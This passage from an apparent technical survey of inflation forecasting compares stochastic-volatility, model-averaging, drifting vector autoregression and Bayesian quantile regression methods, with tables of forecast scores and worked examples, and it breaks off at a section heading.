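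### Simulating a forecast

Each draw that the sampler keeps includes values for the trend and the two log variances in the latest quarter. To simulate future inflation from these values, the computer adds a random step with variance 0.2 to each log variance, then uses the new variances to draw a trend step and a noise term. Next quarter's inflation is the updated trend plus the noise. The computer repeats the process from the new values for each remaining quarter of the forecast.

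Suppose the quarterly steps in the trend have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.0. If we know the current trend and both standard deviations stay fixed, the forecast variance h quarters ahead is 0.09h + 1. The forecast standard deviation is then 1.04 at one quarter and 1.44 at twelve. With a current trend of 2%, the 90% band runs from 0.3% to 3.7% next quarter and from −0.4% to 4.4% in three years.

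We have to estimate the current trend, and with these shock sizes the filter's estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.51. This uncertainty widens the forecast distribution at every horizon, and random volatility widens it further.

| Standard deviation of the forecast, in points | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known trend, fixed shock sizes | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.44 |
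| Estimated trend, fixed shock sizes | 1.16 | 1.27 | 1.53 |
| Estimated trend, random shock sizes (γ = 0.2) | 1.21 | 1.49 | 2.40 |

The last row grows so fast because a symmetric random step in the log of a variance raises the average variance. Doubling a variance of 1 adds 1, while halving it subtracts only 0.5. With γ at 0.2, the average variance grows by about 10.5% a quarter and reaches 3.3 times its starting value after twelve quarters.

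Most of that increase comes from a minority of simulated futures with very large shocks, so the standard deviation alone describes the distribution badly. As a simpler example, suppose the forecast standard deviation three years ahead is equally likely to be half of 1.44 or double it. The chance that inflation lands more than three points above the trend is then 7.5%, compared with 1.9% if the standard deviation is exactly 1.44. The chance that it lands within one point of the trend also rises, from 51% to 55%, while outcomes in between become less likely. This pattern, known as fat tails, becomes stronger at longer horizons because the volatilities have more time to change.

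The random walk in volatility is hard to defend at very long horizons, because it implies that the average variance of the noise ten years ahead would be 55 times today's. It is already a strong assumption at three years, and γ largely determines the width of the tails.

The distribution is also close to symmetric, because each shock is as likely to be positive as negative. After the inflation surge of 2021–22, forecasters disagreed about whether this symmetry is a serious fault.

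### How hard simple forecasts are to beat

Stock and Watson tested only point forecasts. They forecast average inflation over the next h quarters, using an autoregression re-estimated each quarter as the benchmark. The table gives each forecast's mean squared error for the GDP deflator divided by the benchmark's, so a number below 1 is an improvement. The four-quarter average forecast, which Atkeson and Ohanian proposed in 2001, predicts that inflation will equal its average over the past year. The unemployment model adds the unemployment rate to the autoregression.

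| Mean squared error relative to an autoregression | 1970–83, 1 quarter | 1970–83, 4 quarters | 1970–83, 8 quarters | 1984–2004, 1 quarter | 1984–2004, 4 quarters | 1984–2004, 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC-SV | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Four-quarter average | 1.95 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Unemployment model | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 1.48 | 1.78 |

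Of the three, only UC-SV did at least as well as the autoregression throughout. The unemployment model was the best forecaster two years ahead in the first period but by far the worst in the second, when unemployment helped little in predicting inflation. The four-quarter average did poorly in the first period and well in the second.

After 1984, though, the four-quarter average matched UC-SV at horizons of a year or more, and it needs no estimation. For consumer prices it did much better, with a four-quarter ratio of 0.78 against 1.06 for UC-SV, which was less accurate than the plain autoregression. A model that Nelson and Schwert published in 1977, with coefficients estimated on data up to 1971, did better still. After 1984 it gave the best forecasts in 11 of the 16 combinations of price index and horizon that Stock and Watson tried.

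The UC-SV figures also slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Stock and Watson chose γ using the whole sample. The differences are uncertain, with a standard error of 0.18 on the ratio of 0.89 for the four-quarter average. In their 2013 survey of inflation forecasting, Faust and Wright likewise stressed that simple benchmarks are hard to beat.

For point forecasts, UC-SV is mostly useful as a safeguard because, unlike a fixed rule, it adapts when the inflation process changes. The four-quarter average also gives no measure of uncertainty, so anyone who wants a distribution has to estimate that uncertainty separately.

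### Volatility that moves the mean

In UC-SV the shock sizes affect the width of the forecast but not its centre. There are reasons to think they might also affect the centre. Cukierman and Meltzer argued in 1986 that a central bank has more incentive to create surprise inflation when uncertainty about inflation is high, so uncertainty should raise inflation. Holland suggested in 1995 that central bankers who regard uncertainty as harmful would push inflation down, so uncertainty should lower it.

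Chan (2015), in *The Stochastic Volatility in Mean Model with Time-Varying Parameters*, a working paper that came out as a journal article in 2017, lets the data choose the sign and lets it change:

πₜ = τₜ + αₜ exp(hₜ) + uₜ,  uₜ ~ N(0, exp(hₜ))

hₜ = μ + φ(hₜ₋₁ − μ) + βπₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Here hₜ is the log variance of the noise, so exp(hₜ) is the variance. The coefficient αₜ measures how much that variance adds to inflation. If αₜ is 1, a rise in the variance from 1 to 2 adds one percentage point. Both αₜ and the trend τₜ are random walks, and their steps can be correlated. The β term lets high inflation raise later volatility, an effect Milton Friedman suggested in his Nobel lecture.

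The volatility process differs from Stock and Watson's in two ways. First, φ is below 1, so the log variance returns to an average level μ and the average variance does not grow without limit. The estimate of φ is 0.963, so half of a volatility shock remains after about 18 quarters. Second, the typical size of the trend steps is constant.

The sampler also has to change, because volatility now appears in the mean as well. Squaring the noise and taking logs no longer isolates volatility, so the mixture of seven normals doesn't work. Chan instead approximates the distribution of the whole volatility path with a multivariate normal, draws a candidate path from it, and accepts or rejects the candidate. The approximation was close enough that the sampler accepted 98% of candidates. Ten thousand draws for 262 quarters took 31 seconds on a desktop computer.

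For US consumer prices from 1948 to 2013, αₜ is mostly between 0.5 and 2 before 1980 and then falls to around zero or below. The probability that it differs from zero drops sharply around October 1979, when the Federal Reserve changed policy under Volcker. Data for Britain and Germany show a similar pattern. The link from past inflation to volatility, β, is small, and its 90% interval includes zero. A version with constant α fits the US data no better than a model with no feedback, presumably because a constant averages the positive early values with the later ones near zero. The data are about 1.2 million times more probable under the drifting version than under either alternative.

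The feedback also skews the forecast distribution to the right when αₜ is positive, because the simulated futures with large shocks also have higher average inflation. When αₜ is near zero, the distribution is nearly symmetric. The model can therefore produce the upside risk of the 1970s, but only through this feedback.

Chan tested density forecasts of consumer price inflation and, with real-time data, GDP deflator inflation. The forecasts were for one and four quarters ahead, from 1975 onwards, with an expanding window. The table shows each model's average log score minus that of a random walk, which predicts that inflation will stay at last quarter's rate and has a constant error variance.

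| Gain in log score over a random walk | Consumer prices, 1 quarter | Consumer prices, 4 quarters | GDP deflator, 1 quarter | GDP deflator, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend with constant step size, changing noise | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| UC-SV | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Constant feedback from volatility | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Drifting feedback from volatility | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

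Every gain in the table is statistically significant, but the random walk is a weak benchmark, since a single quarter's inflation is noisy and a constant variance can't fit both the 1970s and the 1990s. The gaps between the other models are more informative. For consumer prices a year ahead, drifting feedback beats UC-SV by 0.11 (significant at the 5% level), so it gave the actual outcome a density about 12% higher on average. The two models' point forecasts were equally accurate at that horizon, so the gain came from the rest of the distribution.

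On the GDP deflator, the versions with constant and drifting feedback performed within 0.01 of each other. Chan concludes that the main results carry over to real-time data, but this holds for the gain from including feedback and not for the gain from letting it drift. The model with a constant step size for the trend matched UC-SV on consumer prices and beat it on the deflator, although Stock and Watson thought the changing size of the trend steps was UC-SV's most important feature. Some of UC-SV's later success as a benchmark may come from the changing size of the noise alone. Pfarrhofer used both UC-SV and Chan's model as benchmarks for quantile models.

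None of these density tests goes beyond four quarters, so they don't measure forecast accuracy two and three years ahead, where assumptions about volatility have the largest effect.

### Averaging over models that come and go

A regression for inflation might include unemployment, money growth, oil prices, interest rates or surveys of expectations. Fifteen candidate predictors give 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations, and the best one may differ between 1975 and 2005. Koop and Korobilis (2012), in *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging*, let the coefficients in each regression drift and the weight on each regression change over time.

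Simulating the posterior for tens of thousands of models at every forecast date would take far too long, so the method instead uses two forgetting factors, an approach Adrian Raftery and colleagues had introduced in 2010. The first, λ, governs the coefficients. In a standard model with drifting coefficients, uncertainty about them grows each quarter by the variance of their random steps, which the researcher has to estimate. Dynamic model averaging instead divides the coefficients' covariance matrix by λ each quarter, which adds about 1% to their variance when λ is 0.99. An observation from j quarters ago then counts λʲ as much as today's, so data from five years back get 82% of full weight if λ is 0.99 and 36% if it is 0.95. Given λ and a running estimate of the error variance, the Kalman filter estimates each model in one pass, without simulation.

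The second factor, α (unrelated to Chan's coefficient), governs the weights on the models. Before each new observation, the method raises every model's weight w to the power α and rescales:

wₜ|ₜ₋₁,ₖ = wₜ₋₁,ₖ^α / Σⱼ wₜ₋₁,ⱼ^α

After the observation, it multiplies each weight by the density that the model gave the outcome, then rescales the weights again. If α is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian model averaging, in which evidence from 1965 counts as much as last quarter's and one model often ends up with nearly all the weight. A value slightly below 1 pulls the weights towards equality, so a model that has lost nearly all its weight can regain it.

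Suppose two models have weights of 0.90 and 0.10, and α is 0.95. The first step changes the weights to 0.89 and 0.11. If the first model then gives the outcome a density of 0.10 and the second gives it 0.30, the new weights are 0.73 and 0.27. A second quarter like that would reverse the ranking.

The forecast distribution is the weighted average of the individual models' distributions. Each of those is symmetric, but their average may not be. If most of the weight is on models that predict 2% and some is on models that predict 5%, the average has a long right tail. A variant called dynamic model selection uses only the model with the highest current weight, so its forecast distribution is always symmetric.

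Koop and Korobilis found that their method forecast quarterly US inflation substantially better than simple benchmark regressions and than models with drifting coefficients and a fixed set of predictors. The second result suggests that part of what looks like drift in a coefficient is a predictor becoming useful or useless. The method's weakness is that the researcher chooses both forgetting factors in advance. These factors serve the same purpose as γ in UC-SV, and they stay the same in calm and turbulent years.

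### Testing the drifting vector autoregressions

According to Chan's summary, D'Agostino, Gambetti and Giannone found in 2013 that drifting coefficients and changing volatility were both crucial to accurate macroeconomic forecasts. Pohle and colleagues list that paper and Todd Clark's 2011 study of real-time density forecasts among several that found time-varying models beneficial. Two recent papers give more evidence on the size and reliability of the benefit.

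In a December 2025 paper, Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues modelled US GDP growth, inflation in the GDP deflator, the Federal Reserve's policy rate and a credit spread (the extra interest that companies pay compared with the government). They used the standard drifting model to forecast from 1980 to 2013 and checked how often the outcome fell inside a 68% interval. The results for inflation depend heavily on the number of lags in the model.

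| Inflation forecasts from the standard drifting model | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 68% intervals, two lags | 78% | 71% | 82% | 83% |
| Coverage of 68% intervals, five lags | 82% | 83% | 93% | 98% |
| CRPS, two lags | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| CRPS, five lags | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

At eight quarters the forecast intervals are too wide. With five lags they contained nearly every outcome and were on average 2.4 times as long as with two lags. Grob and colleagues found the opposite in vector autoregressions with constant parameters, where the intervals were too narrow. A likely reason for the excess width is that every coefficient keeps taking random steps during the forecast period. With five lags, 94 parameters drift, and their steps over eight quarters add a great deal of uncertainty.

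The paper marks both eight-quarter coverage rates as different from 68% at the 1% level. It also reports a likelihood-ratio test, which rejects correct coverage with five lags but not with two. The likelihood-ratio results don't match the coverage rates, though, because the test also strongly rejects the two-lag model's one-quarter forecasts of GDP growth, whose 68% intervals contained 68% of the outcomes. The coverage rates are better evidence than the tests. Inflation was falling or stable for most of 1980–2013, so some of the extra width may be a reasonable allowance for a return of 1970s inflation that didn't happen in those years.

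Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues show that if the underlying economy is non-linear, the parameters of a linear model fitted to it will drift, and a few common shocks will drive all the drift. They therefore replace the parameters' independent random walks with a small number of shared factors. This cuts the eight-quarter CRPS for inflation by a significant 18 to 19% with five lags, but by at most about 2% with two. Using two lags instead of five helped more than adding the factors did, since the ordinary two-lag model has a CRPS of 0.18, compared with about 0.22 for the five-lag model with factors.

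To measure what the time-varying parameters add, Pohle and colleagues compared Primiceri's model with a version that held every parameter constant, including the shock sizes. Both models used two lags of GDP growth, inflation and the policy rate. They re-estimated both on rolling windows of 120 quarters and forecast one to eight quarters ahead from 1991 to 2019.

For point forecasts, the drifting model reduced the average squared error by 1.8%, with a 90% confidence band from a loss of 14.4% to a gain of 18%. That band covers all three variables and all eight horizons together, so it is not an estimate for inflation alone. For forecast distributions, the average gain was 6.2%, with a band from a loss of 2.3% to a gain of 14.7%. This band is about half as wide and lies mostly above zero.

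One and two quarters ahead, the forecast distributions for the three variables together improved by about 15%, and the improvement is statistically significant up to three quarters ahead. At longer horizons, it is smaller and more uncertain. Much of the improvement comes from the policy rate, for which the one-quarter gain was 33%. For inflation, the estimated gain in point forecasts was positive at every horizon except two and three quarters, but the uncertainty bands are wide.

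The comparison can't separate the effect of drifting coefficients from that of changing volatility, because the benchmark has neither. The rolling window also lets the constant model adapt somewhat, which probably makes the measured gain smaller than it would be against a model fitted to all past data. The test period, which ends in 2019, includes neither the high inflation of the 1970s nor the surge of 2021–22, periods when a model with changing parameters should have helped most.

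## Forecasting inflation quantiles with fixed coefficients, 2013–2020

UC-SV and the drifting vector autoregressions use normal shocks, so their forecast distributions are nearly symmetric. Quantile regression doesn't require normal shocks. It fits a separate equation for each percentile of inflation, so a predictor can raise the chance of very low inflation without changing the chance of very high inflation. Most studies that applied it to inflation in the 2010s kept each equation's coefficients fixed over time.

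### Fitting one percentile

Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced quantile regression in 1978. They assumed that the quantile at probability p is a linear function of the predictors, xₜ′βₚ, and chose the coefficients that minimise

Σₜ ρₚ(yₜ₊ₕ − xₜ′βₚ),  where ρₚ(u) = u × (p − 1{u < 0})

Here yₜ₊ₕ is inflation h quarters later, and ρₚ is the check function, which has the same formula as the quantile score. The estimator therefore picks the coefficients that would have had the best total quantile score on past data.

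The fitted 5th percentile is therefore a line with about 5% of past quarters below it. The fit depends only on which side of the line each quarter falls, so if the highest inflation rate in the sample had been 25% instead of 15%, the fitted 95th percentile would be the same. This keeps one extreme quarter from distorting the estimate, but the estimate also doesn't reflect how extreme the worst quarters were.

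The forecast distribution becomes skewed when the coefficients differ across percentiles. Suppose the only predictor is a credit spread s, and the fitted equations for next year's inflation are

10th percentile = 2.8 − 0.6s

median = 2.6 − 0.2s

90th percentile = 2.8

With a spread of 2 points, the three forecasts are 1.6%, 2.2% and 2.8%, which are symmetric around the median. With a spread of 4 points, they are 0.4%, 1.8% and 2.8%. The median has fallen by 0.4 points but the 10th percentile has fallen by 1.2, so the distribution has a long left tail. At spreads below 0.5, the forecast for the 10th percentile is higher than the forecast for the median, which is impossible for true percentiles. Separate regressions can produce this fault, called quantile crossing, because nothing keeps their forecasts in order.

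### Turning the check function into a likelihood

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood, and quantile regression doesn't supply one, because it describes one percentile and leaves the rest of the distribution open. In 2001 Keming Yu and Rana Moyeed proposed using the asymmetric Laplace distribution, whose density is

f(y) = (p(1 − p)/σ) × exp(−ρₚ(y − x′β)/σ)

where σ is a scale parameter. A share p of this distribution lies below x′β, so x′β is its quantile at probability p. The check function appears in the exponent with a minus sign, so the coefficients that maximise the likelihood are the ones that minimise Koenker and Bassett's sum.

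The density has a kink at x′β, which makes the posterior awkward to draw from directly. In 2011 Hideo Kozumi and Genya Kobayashi removed the difficulty by writing the error as a mixture of normal distributions:

εₜ = θvₜ + κ√(σvₜ) zₜ

θ = (1 − 2p)/(p(1 − p)),  κ² = 2/(p(1 − p))

Each vₜ is an unobserved draw from an exponential distribution with mean σ, and each zₜ is standard normal. For the 5th percentile, p(1 − p) is 0.0475, so θ is 0.9/0.0475 = 18.947 and κ² is 2/0.0475 = 42.105. For the median, θ is 0 and κ² is 8. For the 95th percentile, θ is −18.947 and κ² is again 42.105. The mean error is θσ, so inflation lies above the fitted line on average in the model for the 5th percentile and below it in the model for the 95th.

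If we knew every vₜ, this would be an ordinary regression with normal errors of known but unequal variances. The Gibbs sampler takes advantage of that. Giri and Zheng (2026), in *Expected Shortfall under the Asymmetric Laplace Working Likelihood in Bayesian Quantile Regression*, write out each step:

1. Draw vₜ for every quarter, taking the coefficients and σ as given. Its reciprocal follows a standard distribution, the inverse Gaussian, with a mean that simplifies to 1/(p(1 − p)|eₜ|), where eₜ is the gap between inflation and the fitted line.
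2. Subtract θvₜ from inflation in each quarter and regress the result on the predictors, giving each quarter a weight of 1/(κ²σvₜ). Combine this with a normal prior and draw the coefficients from the normal distribution that results.
3. Draw σ from an inverse gamma distribution.

A calculation for the 5th percentile shows how a normal regression can estimate a percentile. If one quarter is two points above the line and another is two points below it, and 1/vₜ is at its mean, then vₜ is 0.095 for both. They therefore have the same weight, and θvₜ is 1.8 for both. Subtracting θvₜ leaves the upper quarter only 0.2 points above the line and the lower one 3.8 points below it, so the lower quarter pulls the line 19 times as hard. A quarter four points away has twice the adjusted gap but half the weight, so it pulls as hard as one two points away on the same side. The line therefore settles where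 5% of quarters lie below it, as it does with the check function.

Step 2 is a standard regression with normal errors, so researchers can use any prior that suits such regressions. They can also let the coefficients follow random walks and draw them with the Kalman filter.

### Why the posterior spread is misleading

Statisticians call the asymmetric Laplace distribution a working likelihood when they use it to estimate a quantile, not to describe how the data arise. It would be an implausible description of inflation. Its density peaks at x′β, so the model for the 5th percentile makes the 5th percentile the most likely outcome, and the model for the 95th percentile makes the 95th the most likely.

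Sriram, Ramamoorthi and Ghosh showed in 2013 that the device finds the right place. Under mild conditions, the posterior concentrates on the true quantile coefficients as the sample grows, even though the likelihood is wrong. The width of the posterior is another matter. Yang, Wang and He (2016), in *Posterior Inference in Bayesian Quantile Regression with Asymmetric Laplace Likelihood*, compared it with the variance that the estimate would have across repeated samples. For a model with only a constant and n independent observations, their large-sample formulas reduce to

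posterior variance = σ/(n f)

variance across samples = p(1 − p)/(n f²)

where f is the true density of inflation at the quantile. The two agree only by accident, and doubling σ doubles the first while leaving the second alone.

The intervals can be much too narrow or much too wide. If inflation is normal with a standard deviation of 1 point, the fitted σ for the 95th percentile is about 0.103, and the posterior standard deviation is 47% of what it should be. A 95% interval for the percentile would then contain the true value about 65% of the time. If the researcher instead fixes σ at 1, the interval is too wide and contains the true value 99.6% of the time. Sriram (2015), in *A Sandwich Likelihood Correction for Bayesian Quantile Regression*, found the same problem in simulations with 2,000 observations, where coverage ranged from 57% to 100% for the Bayesian intervals, depending on the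 model and the coefficient, and from 92% to 98% for classical ones.

Sriram, and Yang and colleagues, proposed similar corrections, which rescale the posterior variance after the sampler has run. In the constant-only case, the correction squares the posterior variance and multiplies it by n p(1 − p)/σ². σ cancels, f does not have to be estimated, and the result is the correct p(1 − p)/(n f²). The cancellation is exact only in large samples. *Valid standard errors for Bayesian quantile* (2024) reports that the adjusted errors remain sensitive to σ in small or moderate samples, and proposes a jackknife method instead. A quarterly inflation series has perhaps 250 observations. The derivations also assume independent observations, but four-quarter inflation rates measured every quarter overlap.

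Wu and Narisetty (2021), in *Bayesian Multiple Quantile Regression for Linear Models Using a Score Likelihood*, concede that the posterior from an asymmetric Laplace likelihood is valid for someone who believes the data come from that distribution, but they consider that belief implausible in most applications. They replace the likelihood with one built from the slope of the check function, which is close to zero at the right coefficients. The resulting posterior needs no adjustment to have the correct width in large samples. Because it covers several percentiles at once, it can also measure the uncertainty about the difference between slopes at two percentiles and prevent the percentiles from crossing at the observed values of the predictors.

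The asymmetric Laplace fit also gives poor estimates of the tail beyond the quantile. Giri and Zheng fitted the 5th percentile of 2,512 daily returns on a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The estimate, −1.74%, matched the historical percentile. The average return on days at or below that level was −2.81%, but the fitted distribution implied −1.89%. A single σ governs both sides of the distribution, so the returns above the percentile largely determine the implied size of the losses below it. For normally distributed returns, the implied average distance beyond the percentile is 26% of the true distance. By the same arithmetic, if inflation is normal with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, a fit for the 95th percentile implies an average overshoot of 0.11 points when inflation exceeds that percentile, compared with a true average of 0.42.

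Forecasters mostly avoid these objections by using only the centre of the posterior. For example, Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2022), in *Specification Choices in Quantile Regression for Empirical Macroeconomics*, multiply the predictors by the posterior mean of the coefficients and use the result as the quantile forecast. The quantile score depends only on this forecast, so a misleading interval around it does not affect the score. To describe the whole distribution, they fit a separate regression for each of many percentiles rather than inferring the tails from any single regression.

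This reply is reasonable, but it has limits in samples this short. The scale σ also determines how much weight the data get relative to the prior, so with an informative prior a poor σ shifts the centre of the posterior as well as changing its width. A forecast built from posterior means also leaves out parameter uncertainty, which the simulated distributions of UC-SV include. Cogley and colleagues found that this uncertainty mattered little one or two years ahead in calm conditions, so the omission is probably most serious at longer horizons and in turbulent periods.

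### Which predictors help

Sebastiano Manzan and Dawit Zerom found in 2013 that adding macroeconomic variables to quantile regressions made density forecasts of US inflation more accurate, according to the literature review in *Inflation at Risk* (López-Salido and Loria, 2021).

In a seminar paper, Manzan (2013) started with a quantile autoregression, which forecasts each percentile from past values of the same series. Manzan then added information from a large macroeconomic dataset, either by summarising it in a few common factors or by using the LASSO, which sets weak coefficients to zero, to choose a subset of variables. The forecasts covered 1975 to 2011. The extra information helped forecast output and employment most at short horizons and in the lower percentiles, but it helped forecast inflation mostly a year ahead. A likely reason is that recent inflation already contains most of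 what is useful for forecasting the next few months.

In 2017 Dimitris Korobilis dealt with the choice of predictors by averaging, as in the dynamic model averaging described above, but with Bayesian quantile regressions. He ran regressions with different predictors and weighted them by how well they fitted. Each percentile has its own weights, so unemployment might count heavily at the 10th percentile and hardly at all at the 90th. López-Salido and Loria report that the resulting densities for US inflation were more accurate and better calibrated than those from averaging ordinary regressions, a comparison that isolates the benefit of modelling percentiles separately. They also report that the method was competitive with popular non-linear models, which is a weaker result than beating them.

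In 2018 Eric Ghysels, Leonardo Iania and Jonas Striaukas used a quantile regression that mixes data of different frequencies, so that a predictor observed more often than inflation can be included without first being averaged. According to López-Salido and Loria, the study shows that its measures of inflation risk contain useful information about later inflation. This is a weaker claim than saying that they forecast inflation more accurately than a standard benchmark.

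### Financial conditions and the risk of low inflation

López-Salido and Loria, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, started from the Phillips curve, the relationship between inflation and slack in the labour market. *Inflation at Risk* circulated as a working paper from 2019 and came out in a journal in 2024. The target is average US core consumer price inflation over the next four quarters, and each percentile has the equation

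quantile = aₚ + (1 − wₚ) × past inflation + wₚ × expected inflation + bₚ × unemployment gap + cₚ × relative import prices + dₚ × credit spread

Past inflation is the average over the previous four quarters, and expected inflation is a long-run survey forecast. The unemployment gap is the difference between unemployment and its estimated natural rate. wₚ must lie between 0 and 1.

López-Salido and Loria use data from 1973 to early 2019, split at 2000. In the later period, a wider credit spread lowered the 10th percentile much more than the median, and a test rejects equal slopes at the 1% level. Higher expected inflation, by contrast, shifted all the percentiles about equally. So when credit tightened in 2008, the forecast median fell modestly while the risk of very low inflation rose sharply. They also studied the euro area, where the sovereign debt crisis kept the odds of low inflation high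 for longer. They attribute this to inflation expectations, which did less there to offset the slowdown and financial stress.

They checked the result against other sources. In inflation option prices, wider credit spreads go with a higher probability of inflation below 1%, and the link weakens for higher thresholds. This is useful support because traders' prices don't depend on any quantile regression. A second comparison, with the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, is less informative because the survey densities are smoothed histograms of the panellists' point forecasts, which measure disagreement between forecasters rather than each forecaster's own uncertainty.

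The out-of-sample evidence is thin. For the period after 2000, the model with credit spreads had a higher average predictive score than the same model without them, and it also did better on a calibration test. But the first forecast, made in late 2006, is estimated from only 24 overlapping observations, and only two or three of those can lie below the 10th percentile line, which has five coefficients. The comparison was with another Phillips curve, not UC-SV, so it shows that credit spreads improve a Phillips curve but not that a Phillips curve is the best model available.

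The coefficients also differ when they are estimated separately before and after 2000. In the earlier period, past inflation had a substantial weight in the equation and credit spreads contributed little. In the later period, expected inflation replaced past inflation almost completely. López-Salido and Loria calculated that the pre-2000 equation would have implied much larger deflation risks during the Great Recession than the later one, and much smaller upside risks in the recovery. A forecaster in 2007 using all the data since 1973 would have estimated a blend of the two equations, and could not have known that 2000 was the right place to split the sample. If the quantile coefficients can drift, the forecaster does not have to choose a date.

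### Shrinkage when the tail has few observations

Carriero and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that ordinary quantile regression is reliable only if pT/k exceeds 15 or 20, where p is the quantile level, T the number of observations and k the number of predictors. With forty years of quarterly data and three predictors, pT/k is 2.7 at the 5th percentile. Estimates of the tail coefficients can be badly wrong in samples this small, which is why shrinkage is useful. It pulls the coefficients towards zero unless the data strongly support other values.

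Carriero and colleagues tested several kinds of shrinkage on US GDP growth, unemployment and inflation. For inflation, they forecast the change in core inflation, measured by the price index for personal consumption, one, four and twelve quarters ahead. They used four predictors: the gap between inflation and its expected long-run level, the unemployment gap, relative import prices, and the growth of credit relative to GDP over four years. The forecasts run from 1985 to 2019, using an estimation sample that starts in 1963 and expands over time. In early 1985, the sample had only about four quarters of data in the bottom 5%.

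The main Bayesian version uses a Minnesota prior, a normal prior centred on zero that is tighter for other predictors than for the variable's own past. With the settings used, a one-standard-deviation rise in another predictor should move the quantile by only about a tenth of a standard deviation of the target. A second version uses the horseshoe prior, which shrinks weak coefficients almost to zero but barely changes large ones. The classical alternatives are a simple average of regressions with one predictor each, a regression on a single factor extracted from all the predictors, and a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared coefficients to Koenker and Bassett's sum.

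Each number in the table is the average quantile score for inflation divided by that of plain quantile regression, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Relative quantile score, 1985–2019 | 5th percentile, 1 quarter | Median, 1 quarter | 95th percentile, 1 quarter | 5th percentile, 4 quarters | Median, 4 quarters | 95th percentile, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, Minnesota prior | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
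| Bayesian, horseshoe prior | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Ridge penalty | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 1.18 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Average of one-predictor regressions | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Single factor | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.42 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Shrinkage clearly helps, most of all at the 95th percentile, where all five methods cut the score by between 11% and 27%. It is harder to tell which kind of shrinkage is best. The Minnesota prior and the simple average both improve on plain quantile regression in every column. They do about equally well one quarter ahead, and the simple average does better in two of the three columns at four quarters. The ridge penalty has the lowest score in three columns but is 18% worse than no shrinkage in another. A few quarters could account for that reversal, since about seven of the roughly 140 outcomes should fall below a correct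 5th percentile.

The ridge and Bayesian results are unsurprisingly close at one quarter. With an asymmetric Laplace likelihood and a normal prior of variance V, the posterior peaks exactly at the ridge estimate with a penalty of σ/V. The two approaches differ mainly in how the researcher sets the penalty and whether the forecast uses the peak or the mean of the posterior. Carriero and colleagues chose the ridge penalty at each date by past quantile scores, but fixed the Minnesota prior in advance at conventional values. Estimating the tightness of the prior from the data usually made the forecasts worse.

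At a horizon of twelve quarters, the Minnesota prior gave the best inflation forecasts in the left tail but only middling ones elsewhere. The single-factor method beat it in the middle and upper percentiles, though its tail forecasts varied widely from quarter to quarter.

The predictors contributed little. Relative import prices and the inflation gap improved forecasts of the lower percentiles one quarter ahead, but no predictor consistently improved the upper ones. This helps explain why shrinkage works so well here. The model forecasts the change in inflation, so shrinking every slope to zero leaves a forecast that inflation will stay near its current level, with a fixed spread around it. The gains may therefore partly reflect the old finding that such simple forecasts are hard to beat. The table doesn't show whether they do, because its benchmark is unshrunk quantile regression.

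The 2022 working paper concluded that neither Bayesian nor classical shrinkage had a clear edge, and rated the single-factor method the best overall. In the journal version, Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2025) conclude that Bayesian quantile regression dominates classical quantile regression. Marcellino (2025), in *An improved model to forecast tail risk to macro indicators*, reports that tests typically reject the optimality of simple classical quantile forecasts but not of Bayesian ones, and that Bayesian shrinkage helps most when there are more than a few predictors. The published comparison also covers GDP growth in other advanced economies. For US inflation with four predictors, the scores in the table support using shrinkage much more strongly than they support choosing Bayesian over classical shrinkage.

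## Letting quantile coefficients change over time, 2016–2022

Time-varying quantile regression lets the coefficients for each percentile change every quarter, as the drifting vector autoregressions do for the mean. It does not need a break date, such as the one López-Salido and Loria set at 2000.

### The model

For the quantile at probability p, the model has two equations:

πₜ = xₜ′βₚ,ₜ + εₚ,ₜ

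βₚ,ₜ = βₚ,ₜ₋₁ + ηₚ,ₜ,  ηₚ,ₜ ~ N(0, Vₚ)

The error εₚ,ₜ has an asymmetric Laplace distribution, so xₜ′βₚ,ₜ is the quantile. The vector xₜ contains k predictors, usually including a constant, and the matrix Vₚ controls how much the coefficients change each quarter. If Vₚ is zero, the model is quantile regression with fixed coefficients.

Researchers estimate the model separately for each percentile, often the 19 from the 5th to the 95th in steps of five. With four predictors and 120 quarters of data, each percentile has 480 coefficients, and all 19 together have 9,120.

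Nothing links the percentiles, so the distribution can change shape in ways that UC-SV rules out. In UC-SV, a move in the trend shifts every percentile by the same amount, and a rise in volatility widens both sides equally. With separate quantile coefficients that change over time, the coefficient on a credit spread could stay near zero at every percentile until the 1990s and then turn negative only at the 10th percentile.

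*Dynamic Model Averaging for Bayesian Quantile Regression* (Bernardi, Casarin and colleagues, 2016) is an early application to inflation. It uses the US data that Koop and Korobilis used, with two lags of inflation and 14 other predictors, and lets the weights on different combinations of predictors change over time. When the coefficients are held fixed over time, those on the two lags add up to about 0.25 at the 10th percentile and 0.63 at the 90th, so high inflation in one quarter raises the top of the next quarter's distribution much more than the bottom.

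Some of Bernardi and colleagues' results changed when they let the coefficients drift. Unemployment, which had no clear effect at any percentile with fixed coefficients, now helped predict the median after 1973, with the expected negative sign. The coefficient on the first lag of inflation at the median jumped above 0.6 in 1973. The weight on expected inflation rose from the end of the 1970s until models that included it had nearly all the probability, which fits López-Salido and Loria's finding that expected inflation replaced past inflation. Bernardi and colleagues reported no out-of-sample scores for inflation, so their results don't show whether letting the coefficients drift improves forecasts.

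### One cycle of the sampler

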